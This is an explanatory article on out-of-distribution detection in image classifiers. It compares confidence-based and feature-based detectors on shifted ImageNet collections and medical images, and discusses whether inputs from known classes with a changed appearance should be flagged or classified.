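Suppose the system gives the most specific name whose probability is at least 0.95. In the warbler example, no single species reaches that level for either bird, so an MSP detector with the same threshold would reject both. But the two warbler species together have a probability above 0.99 for each bird, so the system correctly answers "some warbler" both times.

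This works when the uncertainty lies within one group and the group's name is still useful. A bird survey can record "some warbler", but a forager gains little from the name of a group that contains both edible and poisonous mushrooms. The unseen species must also belong to a group in the hierarchy. If the classifier assigns an unseen warbler to a known species with a probability of 0.97, the system will still name the wrong species.

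The coarser answer avoids an error, but the group's probability doesn't show that a species is new. In the example, it is 0.9998 for the known warbler and 0.9992 for the unseen one, which is too close to separate them usefully.

A system can form these answers from an ordinary species classifier. When Lang converted the bird network's predictions to genus, family or order, they were more accurate than those of networks trained directly on labels at that level. The network trained on order labels averaged 75.5% accuracy across the orders. Training on species labels also worked best for detecting unseen birds at every taxonomic distance, including birds from unseen orders. Fine labels can therefore help detection even though they create a larger number of similar classes for the probability to spread across. However, the accuracy results cover only known species, so they do not show how often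 a system would place a new species in the right genus.

Detectors can also use the class hierarchy directly. Hogeweg and colleagues compared the classifier's prediction with the label suggested by the most similar training images and measured how far apart the two were in the taxonomy. A plant label from one and a bird label from the other is a stronger sign of a new class than two species of the same genus. They found this distance important for detecting new classes.

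Lang trained the network to predict the genus, family and higher groups as well as the species. This improved the detection of distant classes. For new species from a known genus, the AUROC rose slightly, from 68.0% to 69.3% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects. The opposite approach, penalising features that reveal the wider groups, reached 69.9% for birds and 76.6% for insects. It moved new species away from their known relatives in feature space, but it made distant classes harder to detect.

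## How do the scores react when a known class looks different?

A classifier trained on sharp photographs may still label a blurred husky correctly, but usually with less confidence. That confidence can fall below its confidence on a wolf, a class it wasn't trained on.

### One number, two causes

In Pearce and colleagues' account, an unseen class lowers confidence because it lacks the patterns that make a feature vector long and well aligned with one class. A change of appearance can remove the same patterns from a known class. Blur removes the detail of fur and whiskers, so the units that detect them respond less strongly and the feature vector gets shorter. A sketch keeps the outline of the ears and muzzle but has no coat colour, so the remaining features form a combination less typical of the breed. A new camera can alter contrast, colour and noise, which changes the responses of the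 early layers and of the later layers that depend on them.

The formula for MSP in terms of feature length $r$ and best cosine $c$ makes no distinction between these cases. The table adds a blurred husky, with invented values, to the earlier ten-class example:

| Input | $r$ | $c$ | Max-logit score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp husky | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.9998 |
| Blurred husky | 6 | 0.70 | 4.2 | 0.935 |
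| Wolf | 9 | 0.85 | 7.65 | 0.998 |

The classifier still labels the blurred picture "husky" as long as the husky weight vector remains nearest. But any threshold that accepts the blurred husky also accepts the wolf.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) offers some direct evidence that features turn away from the training data. At the final layer, the cosine distance from the training distribution reached 0.34 for artistic renditions of known classes and 0.38 for the most heavily corrupted photographs, compared with 0.04 and 0.07 at an intermediate layer. These distances don't measure whether the features turn away from their own class's weight vector, which would lower confidence. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports weaker separation between classes and higher entropy for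 artistic renditions, such as a cartoon penguin and a toy cheeseburger.

### Four altered versions of ImageNet

Most measurements use four collections that keep ImageNet-1K's classes and change how the images look.

| Collection | What changes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Image quality: noise, blur, weather effects, pixelation, compression | ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption at 5 severities |
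| ImageNet-R | The medium: paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, toys | 30,000 images of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | The medium: sketches only | 50,000 images of all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-V2 | Only the sample: a fresh round of collecting photographs | 10,000 images of all 1,000 classes |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the four, and its features stayed close to the training data in the distance measurements above.

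### Full-spectrum tests

A full-spectrum test counts images of known classes as ID even when they look different from the training images, so a detector loses points whenever it scores one of them below an image of a new class. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 images from ImageNet-C and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to the 45,000 ordinary test photographs, and kept the OOD collections the same. For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points.

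*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists the full-spectrum results for each OOD collection. The table shows the near and far averages of those results for a ResNet-50 next to the standard averages.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
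| Max-logit | 76.46 | 57.50 | 89.57 | 73.90 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 56.61 | 89.47 | 73.37 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 60.52 | 95.74 | 86.74 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 52.50 | 92.68 | 80.11 |

MSP loses 15 points on the near group, and the other four scores lose between 17 and 20. ASH no longer leads MSP on near inputs but still leads it by a large margin on far ones.

These averages understate the effect, because nearly half of the ID images are still ordinary photographs. With 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 shifted images in the weighted average, MSP's AUROC on the shifted images alone, $A$, must satisfy

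$$\frac{45}{95} \times 76.02 + \frac{50}{95} \times A = 60.79, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A \approx 47.$$

MSP is therefore slightly worse than chance at telling shifted images of known classes from ordinary images of similar new classes. The same calculation gives about 45% for ASH, 40% for max-logit, 39% for energy and 35% for ViM.

The size of the drop also depends on the mix of ID images. On ImageNet-200, which has the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R, most of the ID images are renditions, and MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls by 29 points, from 83.34% to 54.35%.

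The classifier gets many of the shifted images wrong. Its accuracy is 76.2% on the ordinary photographs and 54.4% on the full pool, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. Some of the low scores are therefore for images that it misclassifies.

Zhang and colleagues single out MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, for having the smallest drop. Its near AUROC fell from 72.85% to 66.17%. In Guglielmo and Masana's list, the detectors Gram and RankFeat dropped slightly less than MOS, but their scores had less room to fall. Gram started at 61.7% and RankFeat at 51.0%, which is close to chance.

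### New classes without a new look

Many OOD datasets differ from the training data in both style and class, so a detector could do well on them by reacting to style alone. To separate the two, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of new classes whose images look as much like ImageNet-1K's as possible.

They took the images from ImageNet-21K because it came out of the same collection process as ImageNet-1K. Then they removed classes in several steps:

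- *Known classes and their relatives.* They dropped every ImageNet-1K class, along with all broader and narrower categories. "Frozen dessert", for example, contains pictures of ice cream, which is a known class.
- *Organisms.* The category tree behind ImageNet mixes biological ranks with everyday groups. It does not place cattle under "herbivore", although the herbivore images include cattle. They therefore dropped everything that the tree lists under "organism".
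- *Classes that people would confuse.* This left 5,074 candidates, and comparing each with 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons. They kept only candidates that share a direct parent with a known class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". That reduced the work to 13,831 pairs, from which they selected 1,000 classes by eye.
- *Unusual members of known classes.* They removed classes that a network could reasonably treat as variants of a known one, like the cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier.
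- *Look-alike images.* Finally, they inspected the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features lay closest to ImageNet's validation images. This step removed "aqualung", since nearly all of its pictures show scuba divers.

The resulting collection has 31,807 images in 637 classes, mostly tools, furniture, clothing and food. A few occupations such as nurse and astronaut remain, but no animals do, so the collection cannot be used to test cases like the wolf.

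### Ranking new classes against shifted ones

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table's first three columns show how well each detector separates a shifted collection, counted as ID, from ImageNet-OOD. The last two use ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID.

| Score | ImageNet-C vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O |
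|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Max-logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Max-Cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| ASH-B | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| ReAct | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| KNN | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 76.0 |

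(Max-Cosine is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weight vector. ASH-B is a variant of ASH that gives all surviving activations the same value, ReAct caps unusually large activations, and KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space.)

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector ranks the two groups the wrong way round more often than not. ViM's AUROC is 31.8%, so it scores a photograph of a new class as more familiar than a sketch of a known class in 68.2% of pairs. (One sentence in the paper states this in reverse, which contradicts the definition of AUROC.) A detector that could not tell the groups apart would score 50%, so ViM does tell them apart, but by how the images look.

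Every detector is below 50% on both renditions and sketches, and MSP is closest to chance. For all five scores in the earlier table, the ImageNet-R figures are within about two points of those implied by OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests, although the new classes are different.

Max-Cosine ignores the length of the feature vector, so its results help separate the effect of length from that of alignment. It does worse than max-logit on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so poor alignment seems to be enough to make renditions look unfamiliar. On ImageNet-C it does better than max-logit (55.4% against 52.3%), as expected if corruption also shortens the feature vectors.

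Some images that the classifier labels correctly also get low scores. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured what share of correctly classified images it also flagged. MSP flagged 18% of those images in ordinary ImageNet photographs, 42% in ImageNet-R and 54% in ImageNet-C. Energy flagged 19%, 61% and 67%, and ViM flagged 22%, 69% and 85%.

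Shifted images may simply be further from the training data than images of new classes are. The ImageNet-OOD paper tested this by dividing ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a network trained without labels on a separate image collection. It then fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each dataset. For energy, the intercept was about 9.5 points higher for ImageNet-R than for ImageNet-OOD. The gap was statistically significant for energy, ViM and ReAct, but not for MSP. The comparison is rough, since intercepts measure the difference at equal distance only if the slopes are similar. It also assumes that the network's distance treats a change of style and a change of object alike.

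### A zoomed ostrich and an untrained network

Zooming in on a photo can lower its ranking much more under some scores than others, even when the classifier's answer stays the same. A ResNet-50 correctly classified a picture of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the bird, the model gave the same answer with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy's ranking fell to 83.7%, ViM's to 61.6% and ReAct's to 61.4%. The zoom may have weakened the evidence for "ostrich" without strengthening any other class, so the top logit dropped but kept a wide lead. This is one chosen image, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

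They also tried ResNet-50s with random weights. Nothing is in-distribution for an untrained network, so a detector using one should perform at chance. Detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they gave blurred ImageNet-C images lower in-distribution scores than ordinary photographs, and noisy images higher ones. Random filters presumably respond less to smooth images and more to grainy ones, whatever the images show. Two other convolutional architectures gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

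Part of the reaction to blur may therefore not depend on what a network has learned. But the reaction to ImageNet-R's renditions, such as cartoons and toys, must come from training, because untrained networks scored them as more familiar than ordinary photographs, while trained networks score them as less familiar.

### How much of the progress was about appearance?

The last two columns of the table show that the gains of newer scores over MSP depend on the test set. On OpenImage-O, whose images come from outside ImageNet, max-logit beats MSP by 3.3 points, ViM by 4.3 and ASH-B by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, max-logit leads MSP by only 0.7 points, ViM has no lead, and ASH-B trails by 0.3.

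Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which ViM and ASH-B differed most from MSP. ViM gave low scores to images that resemble textures, and ASH-B to images that contain text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more images from such different domains than ImageNet-OOD. That supports the view that these detectors gained mainly by reacting to appearance. But the two collections also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD's share a parent category with known ones, so the loss of the gains may partly reflect harder classes. (Under a different standard, which counts the classifier's mistakes as the inputs to catch, MSP did better than all eight other scores.)

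### Subtracting style

Yang, Zhou and Liu tried in 2022 to remove appearance from the score. Their detector, SEM, assumes that content and style are independent, so that the probability of an image's final features is the product of a content part and a style part. Dividing by the style part then leaves the content:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(h(x)) - \log p(s(x)).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the final feature vector, and $s(x)$ contains the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer filter's responses. These statistics mostly reflect style. Both densities come from fitting Gaussian clusters to the training data. A digit in an unusual style has a low $p(h)$ and a low $p(s)$, which cancel out in the score. A letter in the usual style has a low $p(h)$ but a high $p(s)$, so its score stays low.

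They tested SEM on three full-spectrum test beds. In DIGITS, the network is trained on handwritten digits, and the shifted images are digits from another handwriting collection and house numbers. In OBJECTS, it is trained on CIFAR-10, and the shifted images are corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. In COVID, it is trained on the chest X-rays from Valencia, and the shifted images are X-rays from other hospitals or machines. The table gives near AUROC, then far AUROC.

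| Test bed | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | 36.1 / 54.9 | 31.6 / 54.2 | 69.8 / 67.5 | 88.5 / 69.7 |
| OBJECTS | 71.6 / 72.3 | 65.9 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 74.4 | 75.7 / 78.4 |
| COVID | 21.7 / 29.7 | 45.5 / 53.2 | 80.0 / 82.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 |

Of these tests, the one in the COVID row is most like switching to a new camera. MSP scored a CT scan as more familiar than a chest X-ray in 89% of pairs. The change of hospital may not be the only cause, since a two-class classifier trained on about 5,000 X-rays could be a poor detector even on images from Valencia.

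Subtracting style contributes less to SEM's large lead on near inputs than one might expect from the formula. On DIGITS, the density of the final features alone reached 87.3% near and 60.8% far, and subtracting style added 1.2 points to the near result and 8.9 to the far one. Extra training that made the style statistics of familiar images more compact also helped, since SEM scored only 83.0% near and 56.7% far without it.

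In a standard test with only ordinary handwritten digits as ID, the style statistics alone separated digits from printed letters with an AUROC of 99.8% and from clothing with 99.9%, even though they largely ignore what an image shows. MSP reached 88.8% and 99.4%. A near-perfect result on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a detector recognises new classes. Adding house numbers and the second set of handwritten digits to the ID data lowered MSP's AUROC against the letters from 88.8% to 32.5%.

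Removing style makes detection worse when style is a useful clue. In the standard test with textures as OOD inputs, SEM scored 77.3% and MSP scored 99.3%. Yang, Zhou and Liu did not test SEM on ImageNet, where content and style are harder to separate.

### Newer detectors

Later methods have raised full-spectrum results without removing the drop. Guglielmo and Masana's detector replaces an image's largest feature activation with the average largest activation in the training data, the second-largest with the average second-largest, and so on. Every feature vector then contains the same numbers in a different order, so all have the same length. Across the five ImageNet-1K OOD collections, the energy score's average AUROC falls from 84.0% in the standard test to 66.7% in the full-spectrum test without the replacement, and from 86.6% to 70.3% with it. The drop shrinks by only about a point,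 so feature length cannot be the main reason for it in this network.

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, use the combination of things in a picture. Their detector, OCO, splits an image's features into six parts, classifies each part separately, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training data. They tested it on two transformers, a ViT trained with labels and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Average AUROC over the same five OOD collections was:

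| Network and score | Standard | Full-spectrum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, max-logit | 82.5 | 68.2 | 14.3 |
| ViT, OCO | 86.0 | 73.2 | 12.8 |
| DINOv2, max-logit | 81.3 | 67.7 | 13.6 |
| DINOv2, OCO | 87.8 | 77.4 | 10.4 |

OCO has the best average in every column of Dai and colleagues' comparison, but it still loses more than ten points on both networks. On SSB-hard, the harder near-distribution collection, its full-spectrum AUROC is about 58% with either network, compared with 49% for max-logit on DINOv2.

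Recent tests differ on whether shifted images count as familiar. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats them as familiar, using photographs from ObjectNet, another collection that shares classes with ImageNet. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead treats ImageNet-V2, -R and -C as inputs that OpenOOD's detectors should flag, so a low score for a blurred husky counts as a success. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does the same with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for classifiers built on CLIP. In those tests, more training examples did not always improve detection, possibly because a model that generalises well can stay confident on a sketch.

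## Should a shifted input from a known class be flagged or classified?

Suppose a camera takes 1,100 photographs in poor light. In 1,000 of them, the object belongs to a known class, and the classifier labels 800 of these correctly. The other 100 show objects from new classes, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong. The table compares four policies, assuming a detector that carries out each one perfectly.

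| Policy | Photos flagged | Right answers discarded | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Flag only new classes | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Flag everything | 1,100 | 800 | 0 |
| Flag new classes and errors | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the dispute is about whether a detector should flag only new classes or every input that looks different. Flagging new classes and the classifier's errors would avoid both accepting misclassified inputs and rejecting correctly classified ones, but the detector would have to recognise the classifier's mistakes, which is a different task from recognising new classes or poor light.

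The better choice depends on what mistakes cost. Let a flag cost 1 (a minute of someone's time, say) and a wrong answer cost $c$. Flagging only new classes then costs $100 + 200c$, and flagging everything costs 1,100, so the two are equal at $c = 5$. In general, if the classifier gets a share $e$ of the shifted images from known classes wrong, flagging all of them is cheaper when

$$c > \frac{1}{e}.$$

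With an error rate of 5%, a wrong answer would have to cost more than 20 flags. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test gets about 65% of the shifted images wrong, so there a wrong answer needs to cost only a little over 1.5 flags. (This assumes that the person who checks a flagged image gets it right.)

### The case for classifying

Yang, Zhou and Liu, who introduced full-spectrum detection, argue that flagging shifted images of known classes contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. A photograph of a dog in poor light still shows a dog, and a detector that rejects all such photographs wastes the work developers put into making classifiers recognise them. OpenOOD v1.5 adopts the same view in its full-spectrum benchmarks. *COOkeD* defines an input as ID unless its class is new, because the classifier "should be able to classify" inputs from known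 classes.

If shifted inputs from known classes should be classified, researchers can also check whether a detector lowers accuracy on them. Some detectors could do so because they change the network's activations before computing a score. Guglielmo and Masana compared several of these methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that, on average, accuracy stayed about the same as in the unmodified network.

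The weak point is the reliance on what the classifier should be able to do. In the example, it gets 200 dimmed photos wrong, yet a full-spectrum test still counts them as familiar. Consider a detector that gives one high score to the 800 correctly classified photos and one low score to the other 300. Its full-spectrum AUROC is 90%, because the 200 misclassified photos get the same score as the photos of new classes. A detector that accepts all 1,000 known objects and rejects the 100 new ones gets 100%, although it accepts 200 photos that the classifier gets wrong.

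A benchmark that instead counts all 1,100 dimmed photos as inputs to flag has a similar problem. If ordinary photos all get the high score, the detector that finds every error has an AUROC of only 64%, because it is penalized for accepting the 800 dimmed photos that the classifier labelled correctly.

Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier's outputs to detect a change in appearance works against the network's design. Convolutional layers respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or recoloured ones, with the label unchanged. Both are meant to keep the output the same when only the appearance changes. A perfectly robust classifier would give a dimmed photo of a dog the same logits as a bright one, so no score computed from those logits could tell the two apart.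 They also found that training a network to be uncertain about outliers can lower its accuracy on shifted images.

A drop in confidence on shifted inputs is a useful warning only if it happens mainly on wrong answers, and it often happens on right ones too. At a fixed threshold in the ImageNet-OOD tests, MSP flagged correctly labelled images three times as often when they were corrupted. This weakens the argument that flagging is useful because real networks are not perfectly robust. According to that argument, if poor light lowers the confidence, the answer may have become less reliable, and no warning is needed when the output stays unchanged and correct.

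Confidence is also a weak signal of the shift itself. When Wang and colleagues used MSP to separate altered images from ordinary ImageNet photographs, its AUROC was 64.6% for corrupted images and 80.5% for artistic renditions. The energy score did somewhat better, at 68.1% and 87.0%.

The argument from design applies only to detectors that use the classifier's outputs. A separate model can monitor the camera. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, argue that changes in lighting, noise or image quality deserve detection in their own right, because in some specialised imaging systems they can indicate a failure. Their detector uses a filter to split each image $x$ into a smooth part $x_L$ and the remaining fine detail $x_H$. It then learns

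$$\log p(x_H \mid x_L),$$

a measure of how normal the fine detail is for that smooth part. A faulty sensor might add grain that would be unlikely in any image of the same scene. The classifier has no role in this, so its robustness does not weaken the signal.

For the same reason, the detector cannot separate photos the classifier still labels correctly from those it mislabels. If the detector worked perfectly on the 1,100 dimmed photos, it would flag all of them, including the 800 the classifier labels correctly. The formal definition that Viviers and colleagues use also fits dimming poorly. It requires the distribution of the smooth parts to stay about the same, but poor light darkens those parts too.

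### The case for flagging

Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. It needs one detector for new categories, such as bicycles, and another for night-time, when the categories are familiar but the system is likely to perform worse. Slowing down at night can prevent some accidents even if the system still labels most objects correctly.

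The car also has to drive at night, so training it on night-time images may be the right remedy in the long run, but that does not help a system already deployed without such training. The system also need not discard its answer when it flags a photo, since the car can slow down instead. It loses the 800 answers in the table only if it abstains on every flagged photo.

In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial but leave room for it. They also define OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For ordinary image classification, this usually means inputs from new classes. A game-playing system built for only one environment, however, should refuse to act in another. They also mention privacy-sensitive uses and high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a model may be expected to answer only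 on data like its training data.

The paper on full-spectrum detection, which shares three authors with the survey, takes the opposite position on a medical task. Its COVID-19 test counts X-rays from other hospitals as ID and requires the system to handle them reliably. The two positions are compatible if one hospital wants a cautious tool and another wants a portable one, but knowing that a task is medical is not enough to decide which policy is right.

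The COVID-19 test is also poor evidence that the classifier can handle the other hospitals' images. The two shifted collections contain 132 and 243 X-rays, all from positive cases, so a classifier that labeled every image from another hospital "COVID-19" would be 100% accurate on them.

In some applications, the detector should flag a change in appearance. The survey lists forged artworks and industrial inspection as examples. A forged painting may show the same scene as the original, so a detector that considered only the scene would miss the forgery.

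### Ink on skin

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for flagging in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They argue that a change in appearance can make a task ill-posed even when the labels stay the same. Suppose a doctor's ink mark hides the edge of a skin lesion. The lesion is still either malignant or benign, but the photograph may no longer show which. A classifier will give one of the two answers anyway, possibly with high confidence.

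With only two classes, that answer will often be right by luck. Anthony and colleagues argue that the system should still flag the input, because a correct guess does not make the prediction trustworthy. On this view, losing some of the 800 "right answers" in the example may not matter. They also point out that ink is harder to catch by other means than a new scanner or hospital, because the file's metadata can reveal those.

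Researchers trained classifiers on 25,266 photographs of skin lesions without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested them on photographs with these additions. Accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink than on clean ones, and 9 points lower with black ink. These drops are large enough to matter, but the inked and clean images show different lesions. Doctors may mark lesions that are unusual or hard to judge, in which case part of the drop would remain without the ink. A 20-point drop also doesn't show that the ink made every image unreadable.

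In the main experiments, Anthony and colleagues tested whether 40 detection methods could find such artefacts, using three kinds of network and 25 training runs for most results. They expected detection to depend on how closely an artefact resembles what the classifier looks for. They named this expected pattern after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts overlooked someone in a black gorilla costume walking past the players.

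The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18, with clean skin images as the in-distribution data. Red, orange and yellow count as similar to the colour of the lesions.

| Artefact | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ink, similar colour (red) | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Ink, other colours | 68.7 | 63.6 |
| Colour chart, similar colours | 57.5 | 96.7 |
| Colour chart, other colours | 55.4 | 95.4 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected red ink much better than other ink. Averaged over ink and charts, the gap between similar and other colours was 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. MSP had a small gap, but it barely detected the colour charts. With a threshold that rejected 20% of clean images, it accepted about half of the images with ink and three quarters of those with charts.

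The results for ink are less certain than they look. Only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black, and repeating the training 25 times does not make up for having so few images. Anthony and colleagues also tuned the methods that have settings separately for each type of artefact, choosing the setting with the best test results on that artefact. A hospital could not do this for an artefact it had not yet seen. MSP has no settings, so this tuning does not affect its results.

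Two further tests control for differences between images. The first changes only the colour of the charts in each photograph. Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 95.4% to 96.1% and the MSP AUROC from 55.4% to 61.7%.

The second test used chest X-rays and a classifier for enlarged hearts, which appear as bright regions. Anthony and colleagues added a small square covering 1% of each test image. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, with a gap of 6.3 AUROC points between the brightest and darkest. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. With these classifiers, dark squares were easier to detect than bright ones, by 4.3 points. Since the squares were the same in both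 cases, the change must come from what the classifiers had learned.

Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary widely, and the differences between artefact colours tended to lie along those directions. An artefact of an unusual colour can therefore move the features a long way without raising the distance much. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors, though not all.

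These results support the argument for flagging but also show that it is hard to act on. Purple ink was associated with the largest reported loss of accuracy, yet most detectors performed worse on the group of colours that includes purple. Across the ink colours, the correlation between lost accuracy and the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.39. Four colours are too few to estimate this correlation reliably, but the result gives no reason to trust the detector to find the most harmful artefacts.

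Anthony and colleagues also trained networks on images with random changes in colour and brightness, which partially tests Li and colleagues' argument. If training a network to ignore colour makes its confidence less useful for detection, MSP should get worse at detecting ink. With mild changes, its AUROC fell from 69.8% to 63.5% for red ink but rose from 68.7% to 71.8% for the other colours. The other colours have over a hundred times as many images as red, so on balance the prediction failed here. However, the random changes affected the whole image, so they may not have taught the network to ignore a local ink mark.

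One argument for classifying an image with an obscured lesion is that low confidence can convey the doubt, so the image need not be flagged as unfamiliar. If a photograph supports two answers equally, an ideal classifier would give each a probability of one half. But a network trained only on clean images may not do this when ink covers a lesion. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which real artefacts produced logits as large as those of ordinary images. Adding inked images to the training set would help with ink, but they consider it impractical to collect medical images with every artefact that might occur, partly because of privacy.

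### When one change could be either kind

The policy "flag new classes, classify everything else" assumes that people can tell a new class from a new appearance of a known class. A cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier could be either. Every animal in the training set is a dog, so the training labels fit the rule "dog or vehicle" and the rule "animal or vehicle" equally well. Under the second rule, the output named "dog" means "animal" and is correct for the cat.

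How the classifier is used might settle whether it should classify the cat as a dog or flag it, though more photographs of dogs and vehicles would not. Classifying the cat as a dog leads to the right action if the classifier opens a gate for vehicles and keeps it shut for animals, but it is an error if the classifier fills in a register of dogs.

Wang and colleagues define the distinction more formally by describing each image with a set of attributes. Semantic attributes determine the class, and covariate attributes can vary without changing it. For a bird classifier, beak shape might be semantic and the background covariate. The distinction is clear once someone has sorted the attributes, but we can't tell from the dog-and-vehicle data whether the attributes that separate dogs from cats are semantic. Wang and colleagues write that no single way of describing distribution shift is best.

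Whether ink counts as covariate or semantic shift also depends on the labels. In Anthony and colleagues' skin test, the classes are malignant and benign, so an ink mark is covariate shift. They also tested a pill classifier whose classes are no defect, contamination, crack, faulty imprint and scratch, and there they count ink as semantic shift because it is a new kind of defect. None of those classes is correct for an inked pill, but an inked lesion is still either malignant or benign, even if the photograph no longer shows enough to tell which.

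A correct label exists in only one of the two tests, but an operator may need a flag in both. A rule that flags only new classes would flag the pill but not the lesion.

### One photo or the whole stream

A system can respond to a flag in different ways. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inputs that a system should clean up, discard or use for retraining. A noisy photo may need only a filter, while a new species may require a new class. A single familiarity score is little help in choosing between these responses. In the paper's tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10, several detectors separated altered images and new classes from ordinary images, but the scores of the different out-of-distribution groups overlapped heavily.

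They also prove that the problem has no general solution for a single score. Suppose blurred pictures of huskies and pictures of wolves all score 0.6. Replacing the blurred huskies in a collection with wolves leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no rule that uses only the scores can tell the two collections apart.

The theorem shows that some pairs of shifts are indistinguishable in this way if different inputs can share a score. It does not show that blur and new classes are such a pair for any particular detector. To address the problem, Jaziri and colleagues recorded several measures of an image while a generative model removed noise from it in steps, which gave better information about the type of shift. The same proof would still apply if different images could share all of these measures, so the improvement comes from making such matches rarer.

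Many images together can also reveal a change that one image cannot. Suppose MSP averages 0.90 by day, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 0.85 at dusk. For one photo, a drop of 0.05 is only a third of the standard deviation, so it means almost nothing. The average of 400 independent photos has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.0075,$$

and the same drop is nearly seven times as large. An operator could therefore receive one warning that conditions have changed while the system continues to classify the photos.

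That warning would not show which answers are wrong. It could also have a harmless cause, such as more photos of breeds that are hard to tell apart. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 400 frames contain much less information than 400 independent photos. The warning is a reason to inspect the camera or check a sample of answers, which takes far less work than reviewing every image.

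Knowing about the change can also make individual flags more useful. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) considers streams in which the same change, such as worsening weather, affects known and new classes together. A threshold set in clear weather might then reject nearly every input. Its method, DART, continually updates one typical feature vector for known inputs and another for new ones at each layer, and separates the two groups along the direction between these vectors. The paper reports that DART lowered FPR95 by about 40 points under covariate shift and 19 points on clean data.

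This is close to what supporters of classifying want, since the system adjusts to fog and keeps looking for new classes in it. But the adjustment could also hide a fault. If a lens slowly gets dirty, a detector that adapts to the change may never raise an alarm, while the classifier makes more and more mistakes. Catching that fault would still require a separate check on the stream.

### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

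Part of the dispute is a factual question about how well the classifier performs in poor light, which can be estimated by labeling a sample of the dimmed photos by hand. With 100 photos and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 points, so the estimate would usually fall between 12% and 28%. Flagging everything would then become worthwhile once a wrong answer is as bad as somewhere between 3.6 and 8.3 flags. That range is wide, but it would be enough to decide many cases.

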